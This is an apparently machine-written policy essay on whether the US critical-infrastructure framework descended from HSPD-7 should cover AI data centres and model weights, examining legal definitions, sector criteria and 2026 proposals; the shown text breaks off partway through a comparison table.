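# Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 as a Precedent for Protecting AI Compute and Model Weights

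## HSPD-7, AI compute and model weights: the background

In Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 (HSPD-7), issued on 17 December 2003, President George W. Bush ordered US federal agencies to identify, prioritise and protect the country's critical infrastructure. US law defines this, roughly, as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate the nation, such as power grids, dams and drinking water. A later directive replaced HSPD-7 in 2013, but the US still protects its infrastructure through the arrangement that HSPD-7 formalised. The government divides the economy into sectors, assigns each sector a lead federal agency, and works with the companies that own most of the assets.

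Artificial intelligence has no sector of its own in that arrangement. In 2026 members of Congress, think tanks and federal officials are debating whether to add AI as a whole or only the data centres that run it. The debate concerns two very different things: the computing sites where companies produce the most capable AI models, and the model weights, which are the files of numbers produced there.

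### What HSPD-7 ordered

The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive / HSPD-7* (2003) was President Bush's response to the threat of terrorists trying to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure in order to kill people, weaken the economy and damage public morale. Private companies and state and local governments owned most of the likely targets, so federal agencies could not protect them by managing their own property better. There were also too many targets to protect them all, so the directive aimed to make attacks harder and reduce their effects (paragraph 5).

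The directive put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of the national effort. It named the sectors and divided them among the Department of Homeland Security and other departments that already knew the industries. The Treasury, for example, took banking and finance. These lead agencies had to collaborate with owners and other levels of government, conduct or facilitate assessments of their sector's vulnerabilities, and encourage owners to manage the risk. They also had to report to the Secretary every year. The Secretary had one year to produce a national plan for the whole effort.

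In two of its less noticed paragraphs, HSPD-7 treats infrastructure as something with a location, and the harm from an attack as spreading outward from it. Paragraph 31 calls for a programme to map critical infrastructure with commercial satellites and aircraft. Paragraph 32 calls for models of what an attack could do, with special attention to densely populated areas.

### The line of policy from 1998 to 2025

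Presidents issued similar directives before and after HSPD-7. The Congressional Research Service's history and policy review, *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), dates the modern series to Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton issued in 1998. Clinton told agencies to work with private owners to eliminate significant physical and cyber vulnerabilities within five years, and to avoid new regulation where feasible. Progress was slow, and in December 2000 a congressionally chartered commission reported that there was no national strategy and that the official in charge lacked authority over programmes and budgets.

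The attacks of September 2001 made protecting critical infrastructure a higher priority. Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act that autumn and created the Department of Homeland Security a year later. HSPD-7 used the Act's definition and gave the coordinating role to the head of the new department.

Later directives changed the emphasis of HSPD-7 more than its structure. HSPD-7 was asset-centred: it aimed to identify particular sites and systems and guard them. Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005 how much damage causes other than terrorism could do, and in 2006 a government advisory task force called the defensive posture "brittle" because no one could guard every target. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) of 2013 therefore leaned towards function-centred protection, which tries to keep a service running whichever sites fail, and it covered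 all hazards, including natural ones.

President Biden replaced PPD-21 in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), the memorandum kept the existing sectors and much of the all-hazards approach but returned to identifying and ranking specific assets, much as the Bush administration had done. It also directed agencies with regulatory powers to use them to set minimum requirements, a departure from the preference for voluntary measures that dated from the Clinton administration. In March 2025, by contrast, President Trump's Executive Order 14239 called for a larger role for states and localities.

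| Date | Instrument | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | PDD-63 | Directive | Ended in 2003, when HSPD-7 superseded it |
| October 2001 | Critical Infrastructures Protection Act (in the USA PATRIOT Act) | Statute | In force; source of the definition |
| November 2002 | Homeland Security Act | Statute | In force, with later amendments |
| December 2003 | HSPD-7 | Directive | Ended in 2013, when PPD-21 superseded it |
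| February 2013 | PPD-21 | Directive | Ended in 2024, when NSM-22 replaced it |
| April 2024 | NSM-22 | Directive | Apparently in force, under review |
| March 2025 | Executive Order 14239 | Executive order | In force; orders the review |

### What is in force in December 2026

The current status of NSM-22 is uncertain. *Executive Order 14239* (2025) left the memorandum in place but gave the president's national security adviser 180 days to review it, along with other infrastructure policies, and to recommend revisions, rescissions and replacements. The recommendations were due in September 2025, but as of February 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the president had received them.

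The same order called for a national resilience strategy within 90 days. The strategy appeared about a year late, on 24 June 2026, as IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026) reported. The White House titled the document *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) but announced it as "President Trump's America First Resilience Strategy" (White House, 2026), and used the second name again that November in its *Presidential Message on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience Month* (2026).

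The strategy neither mentions NSM-22 nor rescinds any directive, so it leaves the older framework formally unchanged. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) records that a memorandum the same White House issued twelve days earlier, on 12 June, on the government's most sensitive computer systems expressly rescinded two predecessors, from 1990 and 2022. NSM-22 therefore probably still stands, although a president can withdraw a national security memorandum without publishing the withdrawal.

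The two documents differ in substance. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), the text of NSM-22, requires risk assessments to consider all threats and hazards and makes enforcing minimum security requirements a primary federal responsibility. According to the 2026 strategy, the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". The strategy calls for states and industry to take more responsibility for their own resilience, and for the sectors to have fewer advisory bodies and revised requirements for assessing risk. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security had already ended the legal arrangement that let companies and agencies confer in confidence. NSM-22 still identifies the lead agency for sectors such as water and energy, but the current administration is unlikely to pursue the regulatory programme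 that came with it.

The policy also rests on statutes, which no president can repeal alone. These include the statutes of 2001 and 2002 and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, in which Congress wrote the role of the lead agencies into law under their present title, Sector Risk Management Agencies. The role had previously rested on PPD-21, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023), which coordinates infrastructure protection within the Department of Homeland Security. If the president rescinded NSM-22, the agencies would keep their statutory role, but the list of sixteen sectors would need a new basis because it rests on presidential directives.

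### What a presidential directive can do

A directive like HSPD-7 is an order from the president to the executive branch. It can assign tasks, set deadlines and decide which department leads. But under paragraph 38, HSPD-7 is "intended only to improve the internal management of the executive branch" and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. NSM-22 and Executive Order 14239 contain similar disclaimers. A town downstream of a neglected dam could not have used HSPD-7 to sue the government, and neither could a company that wanted its plant on a federal list.

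A directive also cannot bind a private company by itself, a limit that comes more from the constitution than from paragraph 38. To command private conduct, a president needs a power granted by the constitution or Congress, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. HSPD-7 drew on no such power over owners, which is why it uses the verbs "collaborate" and "encourage" when it refers to them.

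Binding security rules for infrastructure companies depend on statutes. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of pipelines. Congress had given the Transportation Security Administration authority over pipeline operators, but for years the agency preferred voluntary standards. After a 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency was able to issue binding directives quickly because it already had the legal power. By contrast, Congress let the statutory programme for security at high-risk chemical plants lapse in July 2023. Chemicals remained a designated sector, but CISA has since been able only to encourage those plants to keep up their defences.

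The legal effect of a presidential order or directive depends less on its title than on the authority behind it. Executive Order 14239 instructs only federal officials. In August 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026), Trump signed another executive order declaring an emergency over the security of the bulk-power system, the grid's main high-voltage network. A declaration of national emergency can activate powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, and some of those powers reach private companies. Adding AI as a sector by directive would immediately change what federal agencies do, but it would change what AI companies must do only if a statute already covers them or Congress passes a new one. The next president could also undo the addition without asking Congress.

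### Training, inference and weights

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. A language model, for instance, takes in text as numbers and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers the function multiplies its inputs by at each step. A large model can have a trillion weights.

At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In later stages, developers give the model tasks, such as writing a working program, and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that succeed.

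The amount of arithmetic explains why training needs industrial sites. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight per token. Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, so take, as an illustration, a model that uses 200 billion weights at a time and learns from 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A specialised AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4,800 years to do this, while a hundred thousand of them working together would need about 17 days. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers house them together in data centres, which need fast internal networks, heavy cooling and a large, steady supply of power. "Training compute" can mean either the number of operations or the equipment that performs them. Infrastructure policy is concerned with the equipment.

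Once training ends, the developer can freeze the weights and run the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight per token, and a single request occupies a small group of chips for a short time. Serving many millions of users still takes a great many chips, and the same data centre may handle both training and inference. If an outage stops both, users notice the loss of inference immediately, while the halt in training delays a model that nobody is using yet.

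### A terabyte and a gigawatt

The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. One trillion weights take about one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each, which is also common. A one-terabyte file fits on a solid-state drive the size of a matchbox and takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Companies often keep the size of their best models secret, so one trillion is an assumed round figure, but a file several times larger would still be easy to carry or send.

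A large AI campus, where model weights are produced, may draw a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a big nuclear reactor and as much as some 800,000 American homes use on average. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt runs half a million chips. Such a campus costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on substations and transmission lines that an attacker can find on a map. An attack on it would resemble an attack on a power plant, because equipment would break, work would stop, and the owner would notice.

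A thief can copy a model's weights in full while the original file stays in place and the service keeps running. Running the stolen copy takes enough chips to hold the file in memory. For a one-terabyte model, a single server with eight high-end chips can be enough, so the thief does not need a gigawatt of power.

HSPD-7 offers little on the theft of model weights. Its satellite mapping could locate a data centre campus but not the weights stored there. Paragraph 24 covers unauthorised access to information and its disclosure, but it only requires federal agencies to protect their own systems. The 2026 resilience strategy also separates protecting knowledge from protecting infrastructure. It treats denying adversaries the "know-how" behind advanced technologies as an economic aim, while its passage on national infrastructure covers the reliability of services. The precedent therefore has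 to be tested separately on the campus and the weights, to find out which parts of a system built for power plants and dams apply to each.

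## The legal test for critical infrastructure, applied to AI

A data centre or a weights file could qualify as critical infrastructure under existing federal law. The definition in *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. 5195c) covers "systems and assets", which may be "physical or virtual". They must be "so vital to the United States" that losing them through "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

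Congress adopted this wording in October 2001, but President Clinton had used nearly the same phrases in a 1996 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure and Key Assets* (2004). In the 1980s, debates about infrastructure had focused on whether the country had enough sound roads, bridges and sewers. From 1996, the concern was what would happen if someone disabled them.

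### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Systems and assets" are particular things, such as a campus, a network or a file, rather than companies or industries. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service called the definition asset-centric and consequence-oriented, meaning that officials identify an asset and then estimate what its loss would do. The definition does not mention sectors, which presidents have drawn up separately since 1996 to organise the work of protecting infrastructure. A single data centre could therefore meet the definition even if AI had no sector, and naming an AI sector would not make every AI data centre critical.

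"Physical or virtual" removes one objection to including weights, since a file can count as readily as a dam.

The phrase "so vital to the United States" sets a national threshold but gives no number. In its 2002 homeland security strategy, the Bush administration wrote that transport is vital, but not every bridge is critical to the whole nation. In 2001 an oil industry council advised companies to rank their assets by what the company itself would lose. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that federal strategy called for a wider measure of economic and social harm. Model weights may be a developer's most valuable asset, but that alone does not make them vital to the country. Auburn (2025), a university issue brief, argues that the definition does little to narrow what counts and that thirty years of broader use have made it harder to set priorities.

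"Incapacity or destruction" means that the thing stops working or ceases to exist. The same statute makes it national policy that any disruption of critical infrastructure's operation be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable". Someone who copies a weights file disrupts no operation. Related laws and policies use different words for the event, the effect or both:

| Text | What happens to the thing | Effect required |
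|---|---|---|
| 2001 definition | Incapacity or destruction | Debilitating impact |
| Defense Production Act | Degradation or destruction | Debilitating impact |
| Federal law on critical electric infrastructure | Incapacity or destruction | Negative effect |
| CISA's national critical functions (2019) | Disruption, corruption or dysfunction | Debilitating effect |
| NSM-22, on systemically important entities | Disruption or malfunction | Nationally significant, cascading harm |

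The word "corruption" would clearly cover a model that an attacker had altered so that it kept running but gave bad answers. "Incapacity" covers that case only on a loose reading. None of these phrases covers copying. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, has a separate term that fits model weights better. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, a "critical technology" includes any technology the president designates as essential to the national defence, and the definition does not require any damage or failure.

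Congress did not define "debilitating impact" either. After 2009, federal officials judged nominated assets by four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and damage to national security. An AI outage would not force a mass evacuation, and it would cause deaths only indirectly, for example if a hospital could not work without the model. The case for AI therefore rests mostly on economic loss and damage to national security.

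### Exploitation and key resources

HSPD-7 adopted the 2001 definition but described the threat more broadly by adding "exploit" to "destroy" and "incapacitate". Attackers exploit a facility by using it to harm the public while it still works, so terrorists who seized a chemical plant might want it intact. The Congressional Research Service suggested that chemicals had joined the federal list partly because plants could supply material for a weapon of mass destruction. In paragraph 13 of the directive, President Bush told the Secretary of Homeland Security to emphasise infrastructure that terrorists could exploit to cause casualties on the scale of such a weapon.

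Paragraph 7 lists six harms that the policy aimed to prevent. A terrorist act might:

- cause mass casualties or catastrophic effects on health;
- stop federal agencies from carrying out essential missions or keeping the public safe;
- weaken the ability of states and localities to maintain order and provide minimum services;
- damage the capacity of private business to keep the economy and essential services running;
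- hurt the economy as one failure disrupts other infrastructure;
- undermine public morale and confidence in national institutions.

An outage at an important inference site could cause several of these directly. A stolen model could contribute to any of them if the thief used it to plan an attack, but the harm would come from that attack, on a different target.

The word "exploit" in HSPD-7 provides a weak basis for covering model weights. The policy concerned terrorist acts, so it did not cover a foreign intelligence service that copied a model to catch up commercially or militarily. The word also appears in the description of the threat and the instructions to agencies, while the definition of critical infrastructure refers only to incapacity and destruction.

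HSPD-7 also covered "key resources", a separate category taken from the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The U.S. Code defines them as public or private resources "essential to the minimal operations of the economy and government". This definition seems to suit weights better because it does not depend on incapacity or destruction, but "minimal operations" is a demanding standard, since the economy and government ran without today's frontier models a few years ago. Officials used the category for dams, government buildings, commercial facilities and national monuments. A related term, "key assets", covered places that deserved protection for their "destructive potential" even if their loss would not endanger a vital system. This is the closest idea in the early policy to the worry about a dangerous model, but the strategy applied it to individual or localised facilities. The government stopped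 separating key resources from critical infrastructure sectors in 2013, according to CISA, but the statutory definition remains.

### The four criteria for a sector

The 2001 definition does not settle when a group of assets deserves a sector of its own. CISA proposed a way to decide in November 2021, in a report that Congress had ordered. The agency listed five guiding questions. The nonprofit group behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, combines the first two, which leaves four criteria:

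1. The candidate is a logical collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society.
2. Its disruption could have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. It faces risks that existing policies and governance do not fully address.
4. Its members need to work together in ways that existing arrangements do not provide for.

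CISA would first consult other agencies and the industry, then recommend a sector only if the answer to every question was yes. It described the process as deliberation rather than "a fixed algorithm". President Biden told Congress in November 2022 that he intended to carry out the report's recommendations, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022). But the criteria are guidance, and a president can name a sector without applying them.

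The third and fourth criteria have no counterpart in the 2001 definition. An asset can therefore be critical infrastructure without needing a new sector, if an existing one already covers it. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*) that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, whether through a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology.

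### What stops, for whom and how soon

Training sites, inference sites and weights fail in different ways:

| What happens | What stops | Who is affected | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training site goes down | Work on the next model | The developer, and later its customers | Weeks or months |
| An inference site goes down | Answers and tasks that the site was handling | Every service relying on it, unless other sites have room | Seconds |
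| Someone destroys or corrupts every copy of the weights | Reliable use of that model anywhere | All its users | As soon as running copies fail |
| A thief copies the weights | Nothing | No user loses service | Never |

The case for calling a training site vital in the short term is weak. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, so they can usually resume an interrupted run from the last copy. A six-week outage therefore delays the next model by about six weeks and cuts off no service. Training is more fragile than most computing. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that losing 0.1 per cent of the data packets moving between chips can stall a run, but a stalled run mainly affects the developer.

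The better argument for training sites is about national security over a longer period. A missile factory that stops work for a month does not cut off a public service either, yet the defence industrial base has been a sector since 2002. The statute sets no deadline by which harm must appear. A training site could therefore qualify if the armed forces needed the model it was producing and no other site could finish the work in time. The second condition may not hold for a developer with several campuses, which could move the run to another site by displacing other work there. Anyone seeking to designate a training site on this ground would have to show how much military advantage a delay would forfeit, which is much harder to estimate than the number of homes without electricity.

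Inference sites come closer to the ordinary meaning of infrastructure, because other services run on them. The effect of an outage depends on whether it stops an essential activity and whether users can manage until the model returns. Hospital staff can type their own letters if the model that drafts them fails. But if the hospital relies on a model to decide which scans a doctor reads first, a long outage could delay urgent treatment, especially if there are no longer enough staff to sort them. A bank that cannot screen payments for fraud has to choose between blocking legitimate payments and letting fraudulent ones through. A military unit may not have time to return to manual planning.

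The vital asset may be the operator's whole network of sites rather than any single site. Because weights are easy to copy, a company can run the same model in many places and redirect requests when one fails. Losing one site then matters only if the others have no spare capacity. A site that handles classified military work is harder to replace, since an ordinary commercial site may not be allowed to take over that work.

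Weights meet the definition only as part of a working service. Destroying every copy would stop the service everywhere, and the developer might need months to train a replacement, but this is unlikely because spare copies cost so little to store. An attacker is more likely to succeed by secretly altering the weights, since an operator could spread the altered file to every site before noticing. Spare copies also weaken security because they give a thief more places to look.

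### Applying the four criteria

Inference sites fit the common-function criterion best because they supply a similar service to many kinds of customer, much as telecommunications networks do. Training sites make a product, so they are more like manufacturing plants. Weights provide a function to others only when someone runs them.

Losing some inference networks would probably have a debilitating effect, and losing a few training sites with military importance might, but the theft of weights probably would not.

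On the third criterion, the answers are almost reversed. Existing sectors already deal with many of the dangers to a data centre, including power failures, cut cables and intruders. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI still needs its own designation because no authority governs its risks at the scale of its use, and because it faces threats that other sectors don't. The group names four: poisoned training data, stolen weights, distillation (training a rival model on the outputs of the original) and reliance on a few shared models. Theft and distillation are probably the least like the threats existing sectors were set up to handle, but neither interrupts a service.

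This is a weakness in the group's argument. Much of the harm it describes comes from outages and corrupted models, but its claim that AI is unusual rests partly on copying. CISA's criteria apply to a sector as a whole, so an AI sector could meet the second criterion through inference sites and the third partly through weights. It would then qualify even if no single part clearly met all the criteria. Officials who accepted the case on that basis would still have to check that the sector's programmes addressed theft.

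The fourth criterion is the easiest to meet. AI companies share suppliers and attackers, and a company that detects an intrusion can warn the others. As the group points out, each company's security stops at its perimeter. But designation would not guarantee good cooperation. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects AI developers and data centre operators to be designated eventually, yet he told CyberScoop that the current sixteen sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

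### How much the country depends on AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation offers evidence on the criterion that matters most, debilitating effect, by showing that AI use is already widespread. Federal contracts related to AI grew by almost 150 per cent in the year to August 2023, to $675 million. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 per cent of federal employees and 51 per cent of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. In another survey, in 2025, 51 per cent of professional software developers used AI tools every day. Banks use AI to detect fraud, and utilities use it to predict when equipment needs maintenance. The armed forces use it to plan logistics and, in the 2026 operations in Iran, used it to help select targets in real time.

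These figures are stronger evidence that organisations use AI than that they depend on it. An employee who uses a chatbot every day may lose some time without it, but the agency can still pay benefits. The examples also mix technologies. Banks have used AI against fraud for more than a decade, according to a Treasury report that the group cites, and utilities have long used machine learning to analyse grid data. Many of those systems are small, specialised models that do not run on a frontier developer's servers, so they would keep working if the developer's service failed.

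One of the group's own footnotes cites a study that supports this. In the 2025 study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 60 per cent of the organisations surveyed had evaluated generative AI tools built for business use, but only 5 per cent had put them into production. Adoption has grown quickly since these surveys, so they probably understate use in late 2026. They also do not measure whether an organisation could carry on without the model, which must be known to apply the statutory test.

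The military examples are stronger. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps commanders process information and find targets. In 2026 the Pentagon made it a programme of record, meaning it has an established place in the defence budget, and it aims to build the system into command and control across the armed forces. If commanders come to plan operations around such a system, its failure in wartime could plausibly debilitate national security even if civilian users barely noticed.

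### Rival and open-weight models as substitutes

Dependence on AI in general does not make any one company vital. If a leading developer's service failed, many customers could switch to a rival or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by some months, so a customer who switched to one would often get roughly the quality it had relied on earlier in the year. That would be an inconvenience for drafting, translation or routine programming. The loss would be greater for tasks that only the newest models can do, such as finding flaws in complex software before an attacker does.

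*The Invisible Backbone* does not examine whether users could switch to another AI provider during a disruption, which is the main gap in the argument that disruption would be debilitating. The power grid is a poor comparison here because a house usually has one electricity line, while a well-prepared software company can connect its product to several AI providers.

Switching AI providers takes some users longer than others. A hospital or bank may have tested one model for a particular job and may need fresh approval before using another. Instructions written for one model can also work badly with another. Organisations that have prepared to use a second provider avoid much of this delay, so the harm from losing a company depends partly on its customers' planning.

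Substitutes also need spare capacity. Suppose one provider carries 40 per cent of national demand and its rivals carry the other 60. If that provider fails and the rivals can raise their output by a fifth, they can serve 72 per cent of demand, leaving 28 per cent unserved. That shortfall may be tolerable if hospitals and the military are served before recreational users, but perhaps not if every customer competes for the same chips. Someone would have to agree the order of priority beforehand, which is a practical reason for the coordination in CISA's fourth criterion.

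Open-weight models help most when a company or its model fails, as in a bankruptcy or a corrupted update. They help less when too few data centres are working, because open-weight models also need chips and electricity.

### Failures that rivals share

The best reply to the argument from substitution is that the alternatives may fail at the same time. Developers train their models on much of the same data, and many applications use the same few models. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many important decisions depend on the same model or algorithm, so one flaw can produce errors in many places at once. A bank and its insurer might buy AI products from different companies without knowing that both products use the same underlying model.

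The group's most concrete example comes from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant. The compromised version had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped the code from running. The incident shows how widely one shared component can spread an attack, although it caused no national disruption and involved software surrounding a model rather than the model's weights.

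Rivals also share physical suppliers. Data centres in different places send much of their traffic through a few internet exchange points. Fibre cables often run alongside power lines, so a storm or an attacker can cut both. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, according to the group, and the large transformers that serve them can take months or years to replace. Where several companies have built in one region, a power failure there could take a provider and its substitutes offline at the same time.

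The reach of these links is uncertain. A regional blackout would leave data centres elsewhere running, and a flaw in one model may not appear in another that was trained separately. The case for treating AI as vital is therefore weaker for any single developer and strongest for what rival developers share, including heavily used models, clusters of inference sites, and the power and network connections that supply them.

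Dependence on AI is also likely to grow, partly because of government policy. In September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, described plans to use AI to defend critical infrastructure and urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working there (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). If utilities come to rely on AI to detect intruders, losing it during a cyberattack could leave them exposed when switching to another provider would be hardest.

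## Naming a sector and its lead agency

An asset can meet the legal definition of critical infrastructure without having a sector of its own, but the federal government organises most of its help by sector. A president who created an AI sector would have to decide which assets belong in it and which agency should lead it. President Bush made both decisions for much of the American economy in three paragraphs of HSPD-7.

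### How HSPD-7 divided the economy

Bush assigned industries to seven departments and agencies in paragraph 18 of the directive. In paragraph 15, he gave the Department of Homeland Security six sectors and three categories of key resources. In paragraph 29, he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to work with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and, where appropriate, the Department of Energy on civilian nuclear sites and materials.

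| Lead | Sectors and categories in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Information technology; telecommunications; chemicals; transport; emergency services; postal and shipping; dams; government facilities; commercial facilities |
| Homeland Security, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Energy | Commercial and research reactors; nuclear materials and waste |
| Agriculture | Agriculture; meat, poultry and egg products |
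| Health and Human Services | Public health; healthcare; all other food |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Drinking water and water treatment |
| Energy | Oil, gas and electricity, except commercial nuclear power |
| Treasury | Banking and finance |
| Interior | National monuments and icons |
| Defense | Defence industrial base |

The split in food followed existing law. Agriculture Department inspectors already checked meat, poultry and processed eggs, while the Food and Drug Administration, part of Health and Human Services, regulated almost all other food. A frozen pizza factory could therefore deal with the Agriculture Department over its pepperoni pizzas and the FDA over its cheese pizzas. HSPD-7 left each regulator with the products it knew, but this meant that one supply chain had two lead agencies.

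The Department of Homeland Security kept responsibility for the information technology and telecommunications sectors, and CISA leads both today. So data centres are already partly CISA's responsibility, whether or not AI becomes its own sector.

### What a lead agency had to do

Paragraph 19 required each lead agency to collaborate, assess vulnerabilities and encourage owners to manage risk, all under guidance from the Secretary of Homeland Security. The wording left the agencies some choice. For example, an agency could "conduct or facilitate" an assessment, meaning it could do the work itself or help others do it.

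None of these duties gave the agency power to compel an owner. Paragraph 20 preserved the authority that agencies already had, so a lead agency could force owners to act only where a statute allowed it. The Environmental Protection Agency could already enforce federal drinking water law. The Department of Homeland Security had no comparable power over chemical plants until Congress granted it in 2006, nearly three years after Bush put the department in charge of that sector.

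Congress later expanded the role when it wrote the lead agencies into statute. These agencies must now help owners identify and reduce threats, evaluate risks and respond to incidents. This work requires knowledge of both the attackers and the industry, so the choice of agency matters more than it did in 2003.

### Additions, mergers and refusals

HSPD-7 listed seventeen sectors, counting agriculture and food as one, and paragraph 15 required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate the need for more over time. In 2008 the department used that paragraph to create an eighteenth sector, critical manufacturing, for makers of metals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment. The department said the existing sectors left out manufacturers whose failure could disrupt several other industries.

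In 2013 President Obama's PPD-21 cut the list of sectors to sixteen. It merged postal services and shipping into transport, and national monuments into government facilities. The directive gave no specific reason for either merger, though one of its general aims was to clarify how federal agencies' functions fitted together. It also made the Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services joint leads of a single food and agriculture sector.

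Jeh Johnson, the outgoing Secretary of Homeland Security, made election infrastructure a subsector of government facilities on 6 January 2017, the day US intelligence agencies published their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. He did not need a new directive or a vote in Congress to do so. The designation covered polling places, storage sites, vote-counting centres, registration databases and voting machines. Johnson argued that elections were vital to the national interest and that cyberattacks were growing more sophisticated. Many state officials objected because states run elections and they feared federal control, and the National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution against the designation in February 2017. Johnson answered that the designation brought no federal regulation and that help would go only to states that asked for it.

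CISA had raised space systems and the bioeconomy, meaning industries built on biotechnology, as possible sectors, but when President Biden issued NSM-22 in 2024, he kept the existing sixteen and added none, as the Congressional Research Service noted. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space already spanned "many different sectors", so a separate one did not "make sense", and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

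Homeland Security had added manufacturing as a sector because no existing sector covered it, but officials later refused to add space because several sectors already covered it. AI data centres look more like space in this respect. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that other agencies already governed the core functions of space systems, while AI has no comparable authority. This argument is stronger for AI models than for the data centres that house them, which already fall under two sectors and have a lead agency.

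The 2021 defence authorisation act now requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate the list at least once every five years and recommend any changes to the president. The president has 180 days to review them and must report the decision to Congress. CISA issued its first report under the act in November 2021, so the next evaluation is due around the end of 2026.

### The proposals of 2026

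On 29 April 2026 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection held a hearing on data centres, telecommunications and space. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026) says the hearing was to examine whether Homeland Security had the authority, resources and structure to defend them. Iranian drones had struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf the month before. According to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*, the chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework did not make clear which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response.

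Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress in written testimony to make space the seventeenth sector, with NASA as its lead agency. For data centres and cloud services, he asked only that Congress require CISA to explain where they fit between the information technology and communications sectors. CyberScoop reported that he went further at the hearing, suggesting a single sector for data centres and cloud providers because their ownership overlaps.

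The other witnesses were broadly sympathetic. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the space industry's information-sharing centre, agreed with Montgomery at the hearing. Robert Mayer of the telecommunications group USTelecom saw a benefit in a separate coordinating council for data centres. Accounts differ on the fourth witness, Scott Algeier, who runs the equivalent centre for information technology companies. MeriTalk reported that all four agreed when a congressman asked whether the US should copy Britain's separate sectors. According to CyberScoop, Algeier took no position and said data centres were already part of discussions about critical infrastructure.

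In June, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) made a firmer proposal, that President Trump amend or replace NSM-22 to make AI data centres the seventeenth sector, with CISA in the lead. The think tank's main concern is "continuity of compute", or keeping the data centres running through attacks and failures. It counts more than 440 "high-impact" public-sector uses of AI, in which a model's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. It also proposes a permanent body to join CISA with the lead agencies for water and energy, because a data centre can fail if it loses cooling water or electricity.

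The American Security Project would limit its sector to the largest facilities by borrowing a threshold from Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on permits for data centres. That order defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. At two kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts runs about 50,000 chips. Electrical load is easy to measure, but the threshold selects sites by size rather than by what would happen if they failed. It would include a large training campus whose loss would delay a future model, and could leave out a smaller inference site that hospitals or military units depend on.

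Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much wider sector in August, with four parts:

- model development, including model designs, weights, software, and the systems that evaluate and align models;
- computing infrastructure, meaning data centres and the hardware that runs AI;
- hardware design and manufacturing, including chip design, fabrication plants and their supply chain;
- delivery systems, the platforms that turn models into services for customers.

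The group leaves energy, communications and other supporting industries in their existing sectors, except for infrastructure built for AI. A fibre link between AI data centres would join the AI sector, and so would a power plant on a data centre's campus. These boundaries follow the technology closely but would be awkward to administer, because the on-site power plant could have two lead agencies, CISA for AI and the Department of Energy for electricity.

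| Proposal | What it covers | Model weights | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, written testimony | No new sector yet; CISA to explain where data centres and cloud services fit | Not mentioned | CISA, as now |
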